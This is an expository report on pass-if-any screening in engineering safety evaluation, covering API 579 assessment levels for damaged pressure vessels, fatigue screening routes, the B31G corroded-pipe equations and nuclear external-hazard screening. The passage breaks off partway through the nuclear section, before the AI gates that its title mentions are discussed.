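# Pass-if-any screening in engineering safety evaluation, and its use in gates for AI systems

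## Checks, gates and fallback chains

In pass-if-any screening, a safety evaluator has several tests or calculations available for the same object and accepts the object as soon as one of them gives a satisfactory result. Engineers use this method to evaluate corroded pressure vessels, natural hazards that might threaten a nuclear plant, and building cladding. It has no single name, and engineering codes and guides use terms like levels, tiers, routes or screening criteria. Companies that develop advanced AI systems face a related problem because they have to turn the results of many evaluations into one decision on whether to continue training a model or to release it.

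Pass-if-any screening accepts an object as soon as one test gives a satisfactory result. This saves work when most objects are sound and a quick test can show it, because only the few doubtful cases need the expensive analysis. But it also means that a single lenient test can let an unsafe object through, whatever the other tests would have shown.

### One vessel, three checks

Suppose an inspector finds corrosion on the inside wall of a steel pressure vessel that has been in service for twenty years, and the owner wants to keep running it at the same pressure. An engineer first compares the thinnest wall reading with a table of minimum thicknesses. If the reading falls short, she calculates the stress in the thinned wall by hand. If that stress is too high, she builds a computer model of the damaged region and calculates the stresses point by point. She stops at the first passing result,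 and the vessel stays in service.

Each of the three steps is a *check*, meaning a single test, calculation or argument that returns pass or fail for a component. The *component* is the thing being evaluated, which is a vessel here but could also be a flaw in a pipe, a flood hazard, a cladding panel or an AI model. The *gate* is the rule that combines the results of the checks into a single decision to accept or reject the component. A vessel can therefore fail the table check and still be accepted at the gate.

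Industry assesses damaged equipment in much this way. API/ASME's *Fitness-For-Service* (2021), known as API 579, is a joint standard of the American Petroleum Institute and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It covers equipment already in use, for which construction codes typically give no rules once damage sets in, and it has three levels of assessment. Level 1, according to the engineering consultancy E2G's guide *Engineering 101*, is fast screening with conservative criteria and minimal data. Equipment that fails Level 1 needs a closer look but is not necessarily unfit. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *API 579 Fitness for Service Overview* gives an example on pitting, a form of corrosion that makes small cavities in metal, in which the engineer starts with Level 1 and then performs Level 2 or 3 as needed.

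The checks in such a sequence can measure different things. For distorted shells, according to Inspectioneering Journal (2020), Level 1 is a simple limit of 1 per cent on ovality, the amount by which the shell is out of round. Level 2 uses a remaining strength factor, which compares the strength of the damaged part with that of an undamaged one. A shell that is 1.3 per cent out of round fails Level 1 but may well pass Level 2. These results are compatible because the shell can be out of shape and still strong enough.

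### False passes and false fails

Any such decision can be wrong in two ways. A *false pass* lets an unsafe component through the gate, and a *false fail* keeps a safe one out. Measurement specialists call these false acceptance and false rejection. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, illustrates both with a single check. A factory makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohm of 1,500 ohms, and about 10 in every 100 are not. It tests each one with a fast meter that is slightly inaccurate, so as a precaution it accepts only readings within 0.18 ohm. Of the 90 good resistors in every 100, it accepts 83 and rejects 7. Of the 10 bad ones, it rejects 9 and accepts 1.

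The test cuts the share of bad resistors among those on sale from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but 7 of the 16 resistors it rejects are good. If the factory moved its limit further inwards, it would ship fewer bad resistors but scrap more good ones, so it cannot minimise both errors with the same machine and meter.

Because of this trade-off, a strict first check accepts few unsafe components but rejects many safe ones. People want a second check so that they can avoid scrapping safe components. The OIML guide mentions measuring again as an alternative to accepting or rejecting, but its calculations cover only those two outcomes. A factory that measures its 16 rejects again can recover some of the 7 good ones, but it may also accept some of the 9 bad ones.

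### Any, all, and one after another

An evaluator who uses more than one check needs a rule for combining the results. Under a *pass-if-any rule* (logical OR), the component passes if it passes at least one check. Under a *pass-if-all rule* (logical AND), it passes only if it passes every check.

| Check 1 | Check 2 | Pass-if-any rule | Pass-if-all rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | accept | accept |
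| pass | fail | accept | reject |
| fail | pass | accept | reject |
| fail | fail | reject | reject |

The choice of rule matters only in the two middle rows, where the checks disagree. In those rows, the component passes under the pass-if-any rule and fails under the pass-if-all rule.

The engineer with the corroded vessel did not run all her checks and then consult a table like this one. She used a *fallback chain*, in which she tried each check only if the ones before it had failed. The verdict is nonetheless the same as if she had run everything and accepted on any pass. A chain ends in rejection only when the engineer reaches its end without a pass, which happens only when every check fails, and that is the one case in which a pass-if-any rule rejects. The same can be put in symbols, with *x* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A component gets through a chain of three checks if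 the first passes, or if the first fails and the second passes, or if the first two fail and the third passes:

x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)x₃ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)

The right-hand side is 0 only when all three results are 0, and the order of the checks doesn't change its value. Doctors take the same shortcut with diagnostic tests. When a positive result on either of two tests is enough, a positive first test makes the second unnecessary, as *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* notes in the radiology reference Radiopaedia. Under a pass-if-all rule, the evaluator can instead stop at the first fail.

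*IRSN Methodology for the Selection of External Hazards Candidate to Probabilistic Analysis* (Georgescu, Rahni and Duluc, 2016), from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, gives a clear statement of the pass-if-any rule. It sets out how to decide which floods, storms and other outside hazards a plant's risk study can leave out. A hazard can be left out if it meets any one of the criteria. To save effort, the analyst starts with the criterion that is easiest to demonstrate and moves gradually towards the one that needs the most complex analysis. The criteria have no hierarchy, so meeting any of them counts equally.

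The effort saved by running the easiest check first depends on how long each check takes and how many vessels pass it. Suppose there are 100 vessels, and the table takes one hour per vessel, the hand calculation eight hours and the computer analysis eighty. If 70 vessels pass the table, 20 of the remaining 30 pass the hand calculation, and 6 of the last 10 pass the computer analysis, then running the easiest check first takes 100 + 240 + 800 = 1,140 hours. Running all three checks on every vessel would take 8,900 hours. Starting with the computer analysis would take 8,036 hours, provided that every vessel that passes a simpler check would also pass the computer analysis. All three procedures accept the same 96 vessels.

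*Nested checks* are checks where whatever passes a simpler one would also pass every more exact one. A chain's verdict does not depend on whether its checks are nested, but the safety of that verdict may. Nesting also has to be maintained. In the 2021 edition of their standard, for example, API/ASME updated the Level 1 screening curves for creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load, to keep them consistent with Level 2 results.

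The order of the checks also determines what the engineer records. The next table shows the record that each order would leave for five of the eight possible combinations of results for the vessel.

| Table | Hand calculation | Computer analysis | Record, easiest check first | Record, computer analysis first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | table: pass | computer: pass | accept |
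| fail | pass | pass | table: fail; hand: pass | computer: pass | accept |
| fail | fail | pass | table: fail; hand: fail; computer: pass | computer: pass | accept |
| fail | fail | fail | three fails | three fails | reject |
| pass | fail | fail | table: pass | computer: fail; hand: fail; table: pass | accept |

In the last row the checks are not nested, because the table passes a vessel that both of the more exact methods would fail. The decision is the same whether the engineer starts with the table or the computer analysis, but the records differ. Starting with the table leaves the same record as for the vessel in the first row, which passes every check. Starting with the computer analysis leaves a record with two fails, and a reader would at least ask why the vessel is still running.

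A *sole pass* is an acceptance that rests on one check, because the others failed or nobody ran them. Every acceptance through a fallback chain is a sole pass, because the evaluator stops at the first check the component passes and learns nothing more about it. Georgescu and colleagues accept this openly. They say that if the frequency of a hazard is enough to eliminate it with good confidence, the analyst need not evaluate all the other parameters that describe it.

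The chain is equivalent to the pass-if-any rule only under certain conditions. Each check must give the same result whenever the engineer runs it, so she cannot choose more lenient assumptions for the hand calculation because the vessel has already failed the table check. She must also settle the list of checks before she starts. If she can keep adding analyses until one passes, the gate is laxer than the written procedure suggests. The gate is stricter if the owner repairs the vessel after the first fail to avoid paying for more analysis, because the first check is then the only one applied.

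### Accepting and alarming

The word "any" causes much confusion in these rules because its effect depends on whether the rule describes acceptance or rejection. "Accept if any check passes" means the same as "reject only if every check fails". But a gate that follows the rule "reject if any check fails" accepts only if every check passes.

Whether a gate is pass-if-any or pass-if-all depends on what it requires for acceptance. Mistakes in classifying gates usually involve alarms. For example, a tank that a worker has to enter may have two gas detectors, wired so that the alarm sounds if either detects gas. This is a pass-if-all gate, although it looks like a pass-if-any one. Each detector passes the air by staying silent, and the worker may go in only if both are silent. In a pass-if-any gate, the alarm would sound only when both detectors found gas at once, so the worker could go in even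 if one of them had found gas.

The same reversal occurs in medical testing. In the case that Radiopaedia describes, a positive result on either test counts as a finding of disease, so the doctor can clear the patient only if both tests are negative. This makes the procedure a pass-if-all gate for good health. The meaning of "false positive" also reverses. OIML gives it as another term for false acceptance, as when the factory ships a bad resistor. In medicine, it means that a healthy person tests positive for disease, which corresponds to a false fail.

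"Screening" is just as easy to misread. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it in its glossary of risk terms as a process that separates what an analysis should include from what it should exclude. Analysts screen out a hazard, dropping it from further study, when its contribution to risk is negligible. In this report's terms, a hazard that is screened out has passed the gate, whereas a patient who "screens positive" for a disease has failed one.

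### Spare checks and spare pumps

A fallback chain also resembles the backup equipment of a nuclear plant or an aircraft, where a second device takes over when the first breaks down, but the two share only their logic. In an NRC glossary example with five pumps in two systems, pumping stops only if at least one of pumps A, B and C fails and at least one of D and E fails. Pumping continues as long as either system works, so the example has the same truth table as a pass-if-any rule.

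In a fallback chain, the second barrier physically takes over when the first fails. In December 2009, vegetation clogged the filters of the pumping station at Cruas, in France, and reactor units 3 and 4 completely lost their heat sink, the supply of water that carries heat away. Risk studies in the 1980s had identified this danger, and the plant had been changed as a result. Georgescu and colleagues report that the plant coped mainly because the refuelling water tank could absorb heat through a heat exchanger in the meantime. By contrast, when a vessel fails the table and passes the computer analysis, no second barrier takes over, and the vessel's wall is as thin as before.

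Engineers call the use of several barriers defence in depth. The NRC describes it as multiple independent and redundant layers, arranged so that the plant never relies exclusively on one, however robust. In pass-if-any screening, an item that passes only one check is accepted on that check alone, even if the procedure lists five.

The difference matters in practice when someone proposes adding another pump or check. Another working pump gives the plant another way to survive a breakdown, whereas another check in a fallback chain gives the component another way to be accepted. This helps if the earlier checks rejected a safe vessel, because the new check may correct the false fail. But if they rejected an unsafe vessel, the new check can only confirm the rejection or turn it into a false pass.

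## When one passed check is enough: pressure vessels and pipelines

An engineer can defend a fallback chain only if each check in it is good enough on its own. Standards for pressure vessels and pipelines are useful for testing whether that is true, because their committees publish the checks, revise them every few years and explain at least some of the revisions. An outsider can therefore see where a check turned out to be too lenient.

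### Four premises

The argument for accepting a vessel on one pass needs four premises:

- *Sufficiency*: any component that correctly passes one of the checks is safe.
- *Same failure mode*: every check in the chain addresses the way in which this component might fail.
- *Limits*: the component lies within the conditions for which engineers designed the check.
- *Inputs*: the measurements and material data that go into the check are right.

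If all four hold, one pass is enough to show that the component is safe, even if it failed an earlier check. Engineers can disregard the earlier fail without cherry-picking, because it means only that the check could not show the component to be safe.

The premise about failure modes is easy to overlook because a check can be excellent for one kind of failure and useless for another. A thick wall protects a vessel against bursting under pressure, but it can still break suddenly at a sharp crack when cold makes the steel brittle. If a chain offered a thickness check and a crack check as alternatives, the gate could wrongly pass a cracked vessel on its thickness, even if both checks were flawless.

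### Why nested checks are harmless

Sufficiency is the most demanding premise, since the engineer seems to need separate evidence for every check in the chain. Nesting reduces that work to a single check. Let A₁ be the set of vessels that would pass the simplest check, A₂ the set that would pass the next, and A₃ the set that would pass the most exact one. If the checks are nested, each set lies inside the next:

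A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₃, and therefore A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ = A₃

The left-hand side of the equation is the set of vessels that the chain accepts. It equals A₃, so the chain accepts exactly the vessels that would pass if the engineer ran the most exact check on all of them. She needs evidence of sufficiency only for that check, and the simpler checks save her time without changing any verdict.

Suppose the most exact check would accept 960 of 1,000 vessels, and 2 of those 960 are unsafe. A nested chain accepts the same 960, including the 2 unsafe ones. If the simplest check also passes 5 vessels that the most exact check would reject, the chain accepts 965, and the engineer has only the simplest check as evidence that the extra 5 are safe. Some or all of them may be safe, because the most exact check can also reject safe vessels.

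Nesting also depends on the data. Two formulas may be nested when an engineer applies both to the same thickness readings, but the full procedures may not be if they use different readings. If she takes a dozen readings for the simple check and scans the whole surface for the exact one, the scan may reveal a thin patch that the readings missed. The vessel would then pass the simple check and fail the exact one, although nothing is wrong with either formula.

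### Three levels for damaged equipment

The levels of API 579, the fitness-for-service standard for damaged equipment, are designed to follow this pattern. David Osage and Jeremy Janelle, engineers at the consultancy E2G, describe the levels in a 2008 conference paper included in E2G's *Petition for Modifications to Title 8, Chapter 4, Subchapter 15, Article 18* (2021). Osage is also the standard's technical editor.

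| Level | Information | Method | Usual assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minimum of inspection and component data | Conservative screening criteria | Plant inspector or engineer |
| 2 | Inspection data similar to Level 1 | More detailed calculation | Plant engineer or experienced specialist |
| 3 | The most detailed inspection and component data | Numerical analysis, such as the finite element method | Specialist in fitness-for-service assessment |

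According to Osage and Janelle, the committee intends each level to give less conservative results than the one before, so the checks are meant to be nested. Some Level 1 checks are very simple. For pitting, the assessor compares the damaged surface by eye with a set of standard pictures, picks the closest one and reads off a result for the measured pit depth. In the 2016 edition, API/ASME allow an inspector without an engineering degree to carry out a Level 1 assessment. They recommend, but do not require, that an engineer review it.

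For many kinds of damage, the standard judges the result by the remaining strength factor, or RSF, which is a ratio of two collapse loads:

RSF = L_DC / L_UC

Here L_DC is the collapse load of the damaged component and L_UC is that of the undamaged one. Inspectioneering's *What is the "Remaining Strength Factor"?* (2022) gives the example of a cylinder that would fail at 400 psi (pounds per square inch) when intact and at 300 psi with a local thin area. Its RSF is 300/400 = 0.75. Engineers use the factor to assess general and local metal loss, pitting, hydrogen-induced cracking, distorted shells, dents and gouges.

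The engineer compares the RSF with an allowable value, RSFa, which is commonly 0.90. If the RSF is lower, she must multiply the maximum allowable working pressure by RSF/RSFa, as the conference abstract *Development of Code-Specific RSFa for Use in API 579-1/ASME FFS-1 Assessments* explains for the 2021 edition. If the cylinder in the example were rated at 120 psi, its new limit would be 120 × 0.75/0.90 = 100 psi. The right RSFa depends on the vessel's original design margin, since a vessel with a larger margin can lose more strength before the remaining margin becomes too small. The 2016 edition therefore has an annex on choosing RSFa from the design margins in the original construction code. In 2021, API/ASME set a minimum RSFa of 0.9 for buckling assessments.

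An engineer whose vessel fails a level can go on to the next one, which Osage and Janelle describe as the usual course when the current level gives no acceptable result or no clear course of action. She can also lower the permitted pressure or temperature or, for a storage tank, the filling height. Or she can repair or protect the equipment by welding on new metal, lining the wall or changing the fluid that causes the damage. E2G tell plant owners that Level 2 often clears equipment that has failed Level 1, which lets it run at its original pressure and avoids a delay of three to five days. E2G sell such assessments, but their advice follows from the design of the levels, because if Level 1 is as conservative as the committee intends, many of its fails must be false fails.

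Only the move to a higher level uses the pass-if-any rule. Reducing the pressure changes the load on the vessel, and adding metal changes the vessel itself, so after either change the vessel can pass a check it originally failed.

Level 3 is not one fixed calculation. Osage and Janelle explain that the committee wanted to let experienced practitioners use other methods. For cracks, they list six alternatives from other bodies, including the British standard BS 7910 and a French method for high temperatures. An engineer who chooses one method beforehand has a single top check, and she can ask whether everything that passes a lower level would also pass it. If she instead tries several methods and keeps the most favorable result, she adds more ways to pass, and the strictest method no longer limits what she accepts.

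### Failure modes, limits and inputs in practice

An engineer following API 579 has to identify the damage and its cause, confirm that the procedure applies, and collect the data it needs before applying any of the levels. These steps closely match the premises about failure modes, limits and inputs. Osage, Brian Macejko and Robert Brown list them as the first three of eight steps in a 2014 paper, also in E2G's petition, and the engineer chooses the level only in the fourth.

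The standard has a separate chapter, or Part, for each kind of damage. Garic (2020), in *FFS Forum*, points out that engineers assess cracks under Part 9 with fracture mechanics and local metal loss under Part 5 by averaging thicknesses. The principles behind these methods are largely unrelated, so he sees no sense in combining their criteria. If a vessel has both a crack and a thin area, the engineer may have to apply both Parts. The vessel then needs an acceptable result under each Part that covers its damage, though any level within a Part can provide that result. Even that may not be enough, because a crack in a thinned wall may be more dangerous than either defect alone, and Garic finds guidance in the standard for only a few specific combinations.

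A check is often limited by what its designers left out of the calculation. Osage, Macejko and Brown describe a simplified Level 1 criterion for how far a local thin area may extend around the circumference of a vessel. The criterion assumes that internal pressure is the only significant load on the wall, and neglects weight, wind, earthquakes, thermal expansion and movements of the supports. That assumption may be close to true for a small horizontal drum indoors. But a tall, slender column bends in the wind, which adds tension on one side of the wall at the kind of section the criterion concerns. A pass may therefore show very little about that column, even if the arithmetic is correct.

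An unsuitable input can make a pass unreliable, as averaged thickness readings show. Engineers can assess corrosion with the average of separate readings, provided that the metal loss is general. Until the 2021 revision, they tested this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and could use the average if it was no more than 10 per cent. If 19 of 20 readings are 0.500 inch and one is 0.350 inch, the mean is 0.4925 inch and the coefficient of variation is 6.8 per cent. The old rule therefore allows the average, which does not reveal the spot that has lost 30 per cent of the surrounding thickness.

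The committee replaced this test with a requirement that the smallest reading be at least 0.9 times the average. In the example, 0.9 × 0.4925 is about 0.443 inch, so the 0.350-inch reading rules out using the average. In a preview of the new edition that E2G attached to its petition, Macejko explains that the change was meant to stop engineers from "washing out" local damage. The new edition also revises the spacing for ultrasonic readings where the corroded surface isn't visible, and recommends validating any reading of 0.100 inch or less.

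A further calculation does not necessarily correct an inspection error. Level 2 uses inspection information similar to that for Level 1, so a thin spot that the inspector missed is missing from both assessments. If the vessel fails Level 1 and passes Level 2, the pass is no more reliable than the inspection readings it is based on.

### Keeping the levels nested

The 2021 edition shows that engineers can restore nesting after it has been lost, and that they have to do so separately for each kind of damage. The committee brought the Level 1 curves for creep back into line with Level 2, but Macejko's preview still listed the corresponding task for cracks in Part 9 as future work. He attributes the need for that work partly to recent updates to the Level 2 method, such as new data on steel toughness.

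The direction of an update determines whether it breaks the nesting. If the committee makes Level 2 more lenient and leaves Level 1 alone, everything that passes Level 1 still passes Level 2, and the only loss is that more vessels need the longer calculation than if Level 1 had been relaxed too. If it makes Level 2 stricter, some vessels that pass the old Level 1 curves may now fail Level 2. No one will notice this in ordinary assessments, because the engineer stops once the vessel has passed Level 1. To find the gap, someone has to run both levels on the same cases.

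Macejko lists a complete rewrite of the Level 1 and Level 2 procedures and acceptance criteria in Part 3, on brittle fracture, to deal with "numerous discrepancies and deficiencies". That wording doesn't show how many of the deficiencies made the checks too lenient, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that engineers could already rely on each level alone.

Nesting also doesn't protect against errors in the more exact check. For cracks running around a cylinder under internal pressure, the committee found errors in the reference stress solutions, which are formulas for the stress that drives collapse at a cracked section. It also found other errors in the crack procedures, and these could sometimes produce non-conservative results. If Level 1 curves are perfectly consistent with a mistaken Level 2 calculation, both levels accept the same unsafe vessels. In the notation above, the union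 still equals A₃, but A₃ includes unsafe vessels.

Part 8, on weld misalignment and distorted shells, presents a different difficulty because Level 1 limits ovality while Level 2 uses the remaining strength factor, as in the earlier example of the oval shell. The 1 per cent limit comes from the ASME construction code, according to Garic. Nesting fails if a shell can meet that limit and still have too little remaining strength. The extra stress from a given ovality depends on the diameter, the wall thickness and the pressure, which a fixed percentage does not take into account. The 1 per cent rule may be conservative for the whole range of vessels in service, but the committee has to show this by calculation because comparing the two written criteria is not enough.

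A chain can also be missing a step. The committee removed the Level 2 procedure for bulges in the 2007 edition, and Macejko still listed developing new ones as future work in 2021. For bulges, there was therefore no intermediate calculation to compare with the simplest result.

### Results that a later edition would reject

Revisions of a standard are some of the best evidence on whether one passed check is enough, because a committee that tightens a check is conceding that passing the old version was not always sufficient. In July 2021, E2G petitioned California's workplace safety regulators (Petition 593) to replace the edition of API 579 cited in the state's refinery rules, which was the first edition, from 2000. E2G stated that many results obtained with that edition would no longer be acceptable under the 2016 edition, and that the edition due in 2021 would rule out more.

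The fitness-for-service rules once let engineers assess vessels built to Division 1 of ASME's vessel code with the allowable stresses from Division 2, a separate set of rules. When engineers first had this option, Division 2 used a safety factor of 3. In 2007, ASME reduced the factor to 2.4, which raises the allowable stress by a quarter wherever that factor sets the limit. This made the option more lenient without anyone rewriting it. The committee decided that the resulting margin was inappropriate for Division 1 vessels and withdrew the option in the 2021 edition.

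Failures in service can lead to a stricter check, as happened with flanges, the heavy rings that join sections of pipe. To protect against brittle fracture, engineers assign each component a minimum temperature at which it may carry pressure. The 2021 revision sets this at −20°F (−29°C) for certain as-forged flanges made before 1989, but at 0°F (−18°C) for those made in 1989 or later. Macejko traces the cutoff to a 1996 report of several flange failures at the oil company Amoco's plants, and to the 1998 failure of a flange installed in 1990. A newer flange under pressure at −10°F would pass with the −20°F limit but fails the revised check.

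The petition also mentions corrosion close to a nozzle, where a pipe enters the vessel. In some cases, the averaging procedure allowed more metal loss beside the nozzle than farther away, although the opening already weakens the wall there. The committee changed the length over which engineers average the readings.

E2G had an interest in the outcome, since its staff help write the standard and it sells assessments based on it. Berg (2021), who evaluated the petition for Cal/OSHA, the state's safety agency, supported it on a narrower point. He agreed in *Evaluation of Petition 593* that the 2000 edition leaves out many kinds of damage common in the petroleum industry. He repeated E2G's claim about results that would no longer be acceptable, but did not independently test it. He also reported that the agency had allowed applicants to use a newer edition when the 2000 edition left out a kind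 of damage.

California's oversight rules make the leniency of Level 1 especially important. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *§6857. Vessels, Boilers and Pressure Relief Devices* requires an employer to get the state's approval for its fitness-for-service programme and renew it every three years. The programme must include a procedure for notifying the state by the next business day whenever the employer starts a Level 2 or Level 3 evaluation, and the state can reject the result and take the vessel out of service. Level 1 evaluations require no such notice, which is a sensible use of an inspector's time if Level 1 is the most conservative check. If an outdated Level 1 check is too lenient, the state won't be notified of the vessels that wrongly pass it.

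Berg recommended adopting the 2016 edition. In its *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*, California's standards board noted that state law requires a specific title and date, so it could not adopt "the latest edition". It proposed that a committee consider the 2016 edition or whichever was newest when the committee met. The board's later list, *Petition Decisions*, records petition 593 as granted in part. The department's published text of §6857 still refers to the 2000 edition and lists no amendments after 2006.

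According to the board's decision, the 2016 edition also lets the engineer choose whether to apply the latest codes, the codes from the time of the vessel's construction, or a combination. She may have good reasons for her choice, since an old vessel need not meet every modern rule. But if she chooses after seeing which edition the vessel passes, each edition becomes another check in the pass-if-any screen.

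### Three routes past a fatigue analysis

Repeated changes in pressure or temperature can make cracks grow until a vessel fails, even if no single change comes close to breaking it. Engineers call this fatigue, and a full analysis of it takes considerable work. For new vessels, paragraph 5.5.2 of ASME's *Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code*, Section VIII, Division 2, has an explicit pass-if-any rule that lets a designer omit the analysis if the component satisfies any one of three screening options.

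| Route | Conditions that must hold together |
|---|---|
| Comparable equipment | Successful service over a sufficient time, on comparable equipment, under a similar history of loads, with attention to harmful design features |
| Method A | A specified minimum tensile strength of at most 80,000 psi, and a total number of load cycles within a fixed limit |
| Method B | Separate limits on pressure cycles, pressure fluctuations, temperature differences and mechanical loads, all of which the component must meet |

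Passing any one route is enough, but passing a route means meeting all of its conditions. In Method A, the designer adds up four counts: full pressure cycles, large pressure fluctuations during operation, effective changes in temperature difference, and temperature cycles at welds between metals that expand differently. For most parts of integral construction, which have no separate reinforcing pads or similar attachments, the total may not exceed 1,000. Because the limit applies to the total, a part with 600 full pressure cycles and 500 effective temperature changes fails Method A, although each count is below 1,000. For nozzles and attachments of non-integral construction in the sharply curved part of a vessel's head, the limit is 60.

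Method B has no such ceiling on material strength, and the designer uses fatigue curves to set limits for the particular vessel. A component must satisfy every applicable limit, so a comfortable margin on pressure cycles cannot make up for an excessive temperature difference. If the specified number of cycles exceeds one million, none of the screening options applies and the designer must carry out the analysis.

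Methods A and B both use fatigue test data, and an engineer can work backwards from their limits to the damage they permit. Relying on comparable equipment is much harder to justify as sufficient, because the relevant paragraph of the code does not define key terms such as "comparable" and "sufficient time" numerically. The code lists features the designer should consider because they could make a comparison misleading, including threaded connections, partial-penetration welds and abrupt changes of thickness, but she must judge how much each one matters.

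Fatigue also makes a good service record less informative than it seems. Damage builds up with every cycle, and a vessel may run without visible trouble for most of its life before a crack becomes dangerous. Twenty years of success with an older vessel are therefore weak evidence that a new one will survive its thirtieth year. A record is also weak evidence if it covers only a few vessels. If ten comparable vessels have all survived, and their failures are independent, the failure probability for each could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because ten vessels that each had a 74 per cent chance of surviving would all survive about 5 per cent of the time.

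The experience route has one advantage over the calculations, which is that the survival of real vessels reflects their residual stresses, imperfect welds and unplanned shutdowns, including any a designer would have left out. A long record from many vessels with closely matching designs and loads can be strong evidence. But the pass-if-any rule gives the same exemption to a designer with a few loosely similar vessels as to one with a large fleet of near-identical ones, if each can persuade the design reviewer that the equipment is comparable.

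### Two equations for one corroded pipe

Pipeline operators face a choice between two calculations that stand at the same level. ASME's B31G, a manual for judging the strength of corroded pipe, includes an original equation and a Modified one, and the user selects the method as part of the Level 1 evaluation. Both estimate the pressure at which a corroded pipe would burst, and both need only the length and greatest depth of the corroded area. They can be written in a common form:

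P = (2t/D) × S × [1 − k(d/t)] / [1 − k(d/t)/M]

Here P is the burst pressure, D the pipe's diameter, t its wall thickness and d the depth of the flaw. S is the flow stress, an estimate of the stress at which the steel gives way, and k expresses how much metal a flaw of a given depth is assumed to remove. M is the Folias factor, which accounts for the wall bulging around the flaw. It depends on the flaw's length L through z = L²/(Dt).

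| | Original B31G | Modified B31G |
|---|---|---|
| Flow stress S | 1.1 × yield strength | yield strength + 10,000 psi |
| Metal loss k | 2/3 | 0.85 |
| Folias factor M | √(1 + 0.8z) | √(1 + 0.6275z − 0.003375z²) |

These forms apply to flaws of moderate length, with z up to 20 for the original equation and 50 for the Modified one. *Folias Factor*, a guide from the pipeline software company Technical Toolboxes, says the value of 2/3 comes from treating the flaw as a parabola. It describes the Modified version of M as more exact and less conservative. That is true of M alone, but the Modified equation also has a larger k, which reduces the predicted strength as a flaw gets deeper.

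In this example, a pipe has a diameter of 24 inches, a wall thickness of 0.375 inch and a specified yield strength of 52,000 psi. The corroded area is 6 inches long, so z is 4. The Folias factor is 2.05 in the original equation and 1.86 in the Modified one. The pipe must have a predicted burst pressure of at least 1,200 psi, which is the requirement for running it at 960 psi with a safety factor of 1.25.

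| Depth of flaw | Original (psi) | Modified (psi) | Passes at 1,200 psi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,657 | 1,770 | both |
| 40% | 1,507 | 1,565 | both |
| 50% | 1,423 | 1,444 | both |
| 60% | 1,333 | 1,308 | both |
| 70% | 1,234 | 1,154 | original only |
| 80% | 1,128 | 978 | neither |

The Modified equation predicts a higher burst pressure for shallow flaws because its flow stress is 62,000 psi, against 57,200 psi in the original. Its larger value of k lowers the predicted pressure more as the flaw deepens, and the two predictions cross at a depth of about 55 per cent. At a required pressure of 1,200 psi, this flaw passes the Modified equation up to a depth of 67 per cent and the original up to 73 per cent. At 1,500 psi the order reverses, with limits of about 46 per cent under the Modified equation and 41 per cent under the original.

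Neither equation is always stricter than the other, even at the same required pressure. For a second flaw in the pipe, 14 inches long and 50 per cent deep, the original method predicts a burst pressure of about 894 psi, because it treats a flaw this long as having the same depth throughout. The Modified equation predicts about 1,260 psi. At a required pressure of 1,200 psi, this flaw passes only the Modified check, while the 6-inch flaw at 70 per cent depth passes only the original.

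An operator who uses only one of the equations for the whole pipeline rejects one of these two flaws, while an operator who runs both and accepts any flaw that passes either one keeps both in service. The second operator therefore needs evidence that each equation is sufficient on its own. Choosing the higher of two uncertain estimates each time also tends to favour whichever one is too high.

The safety factor is meant to absorb some of that error. For the 6-inch flaw at 70 per cent depth, the predicted burst pressure is 1.29 times the operating pressure under the original equation and 1.20 times under the Modified one. Both predictions are above the operating pressure of 960 psi, so the results differ only on whether the pipe has enough margin. The margin is required because the equations, the measurements and the steel all vary. An operator who treats a fail as harmless because the predicted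 burst pressure exceeds the operating pressure defeats part of the limit's purpose.

Burst tests can show whether an equation is safe to rely on alone. Engineers seal the ends of a length of corroded pipe, raise the pressure until it fails, and divide the actual burst pressure by the prediction. A mean ratio above 1 indicates that the equation is conservative on average, but the scatter is just as important. Suppose that one equation has a mean ratio of 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a mean of 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two standard deviations below the mean, the ratio is 1.10 for the first equation but 0.80 for the second, which means that the pipe burst at a pressure 20 per cent below the prediction. The second equation is therefore more dangerous to rely on alone, even though it is more conservative on average.

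An average over a whole set of tests may also hide how the equations perform on flaws that pass one check and fail the other. Most specimens might have flaws shallow enough to pass both checks or deep enough to fail both. To justify accepting a pipe that passes either check, engineers would need to burst enough pipes that pass only the original check, and enough that pass only the Modified one, and find that both groups hold the required pressure.

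## Screening out hazards at nuclear plants

Analysts at a nuclear plant apply a pass-if-any rule to dozens of hazards that all threaten the same reactor, so the small risks of the hazards they screen out add up, whereas a pipeline operator decides about each corroded pipe separately.

### From 68 hazards to four families

Nuclear operators estimate the risk of an accident with a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model of how equipment failures, human errors and outside events could damage the reactor, and how often. The outside events, called external hazards, include floods, aircraft crashes and solar storms. *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, an online guide from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), starts from a catalogue of about 68 hazards, roughly 50 natural and 12 man-made. Each site should then add any local hazard the catalogue misses.

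Analyzing all 68 hazards in detail would be impractical. For each one, the analyst has to estimate how often it reaches each intensity, which equipment it would damage, and whether the operators could still cool the fuel. A Belgian example suggests that most of this work would be wasted. In *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium*, Golovchuk and Van Opstal (2018) screened 73 natural and 24 man-made hazards for the plants at Doel and Tihange. Only four families remained: earthquakes, external flooding, loss of off-site power and loss of the main heat sink.

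The numerical part of the screening uses two quantities. The *core damage frequency* (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. At a CDF of 10⁻⁶ a year, such an accident would happen once in a million years on average. The *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP) is the probability of core damage once a particular hazard has occurred. Multiplying it by the frequency of the hazard gives the hazard's share of the CDF:

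CDF from a hazard = frequency of the hazard × CCDP

If a certain flood happens once in 200,000 years (5 × 10⁻⁶ a year) and would damage the core one time in twenty, it adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the plant's CDF.

### Any one ground is enough

Under EPRI's guidance, an analyst can drop a hazard without any calculation if one of these conditions holds:

- The hazard cannot occur at the site, like a tsunami far inland.
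- It develops so slowly that staff can be confident of completing protective measures in time.
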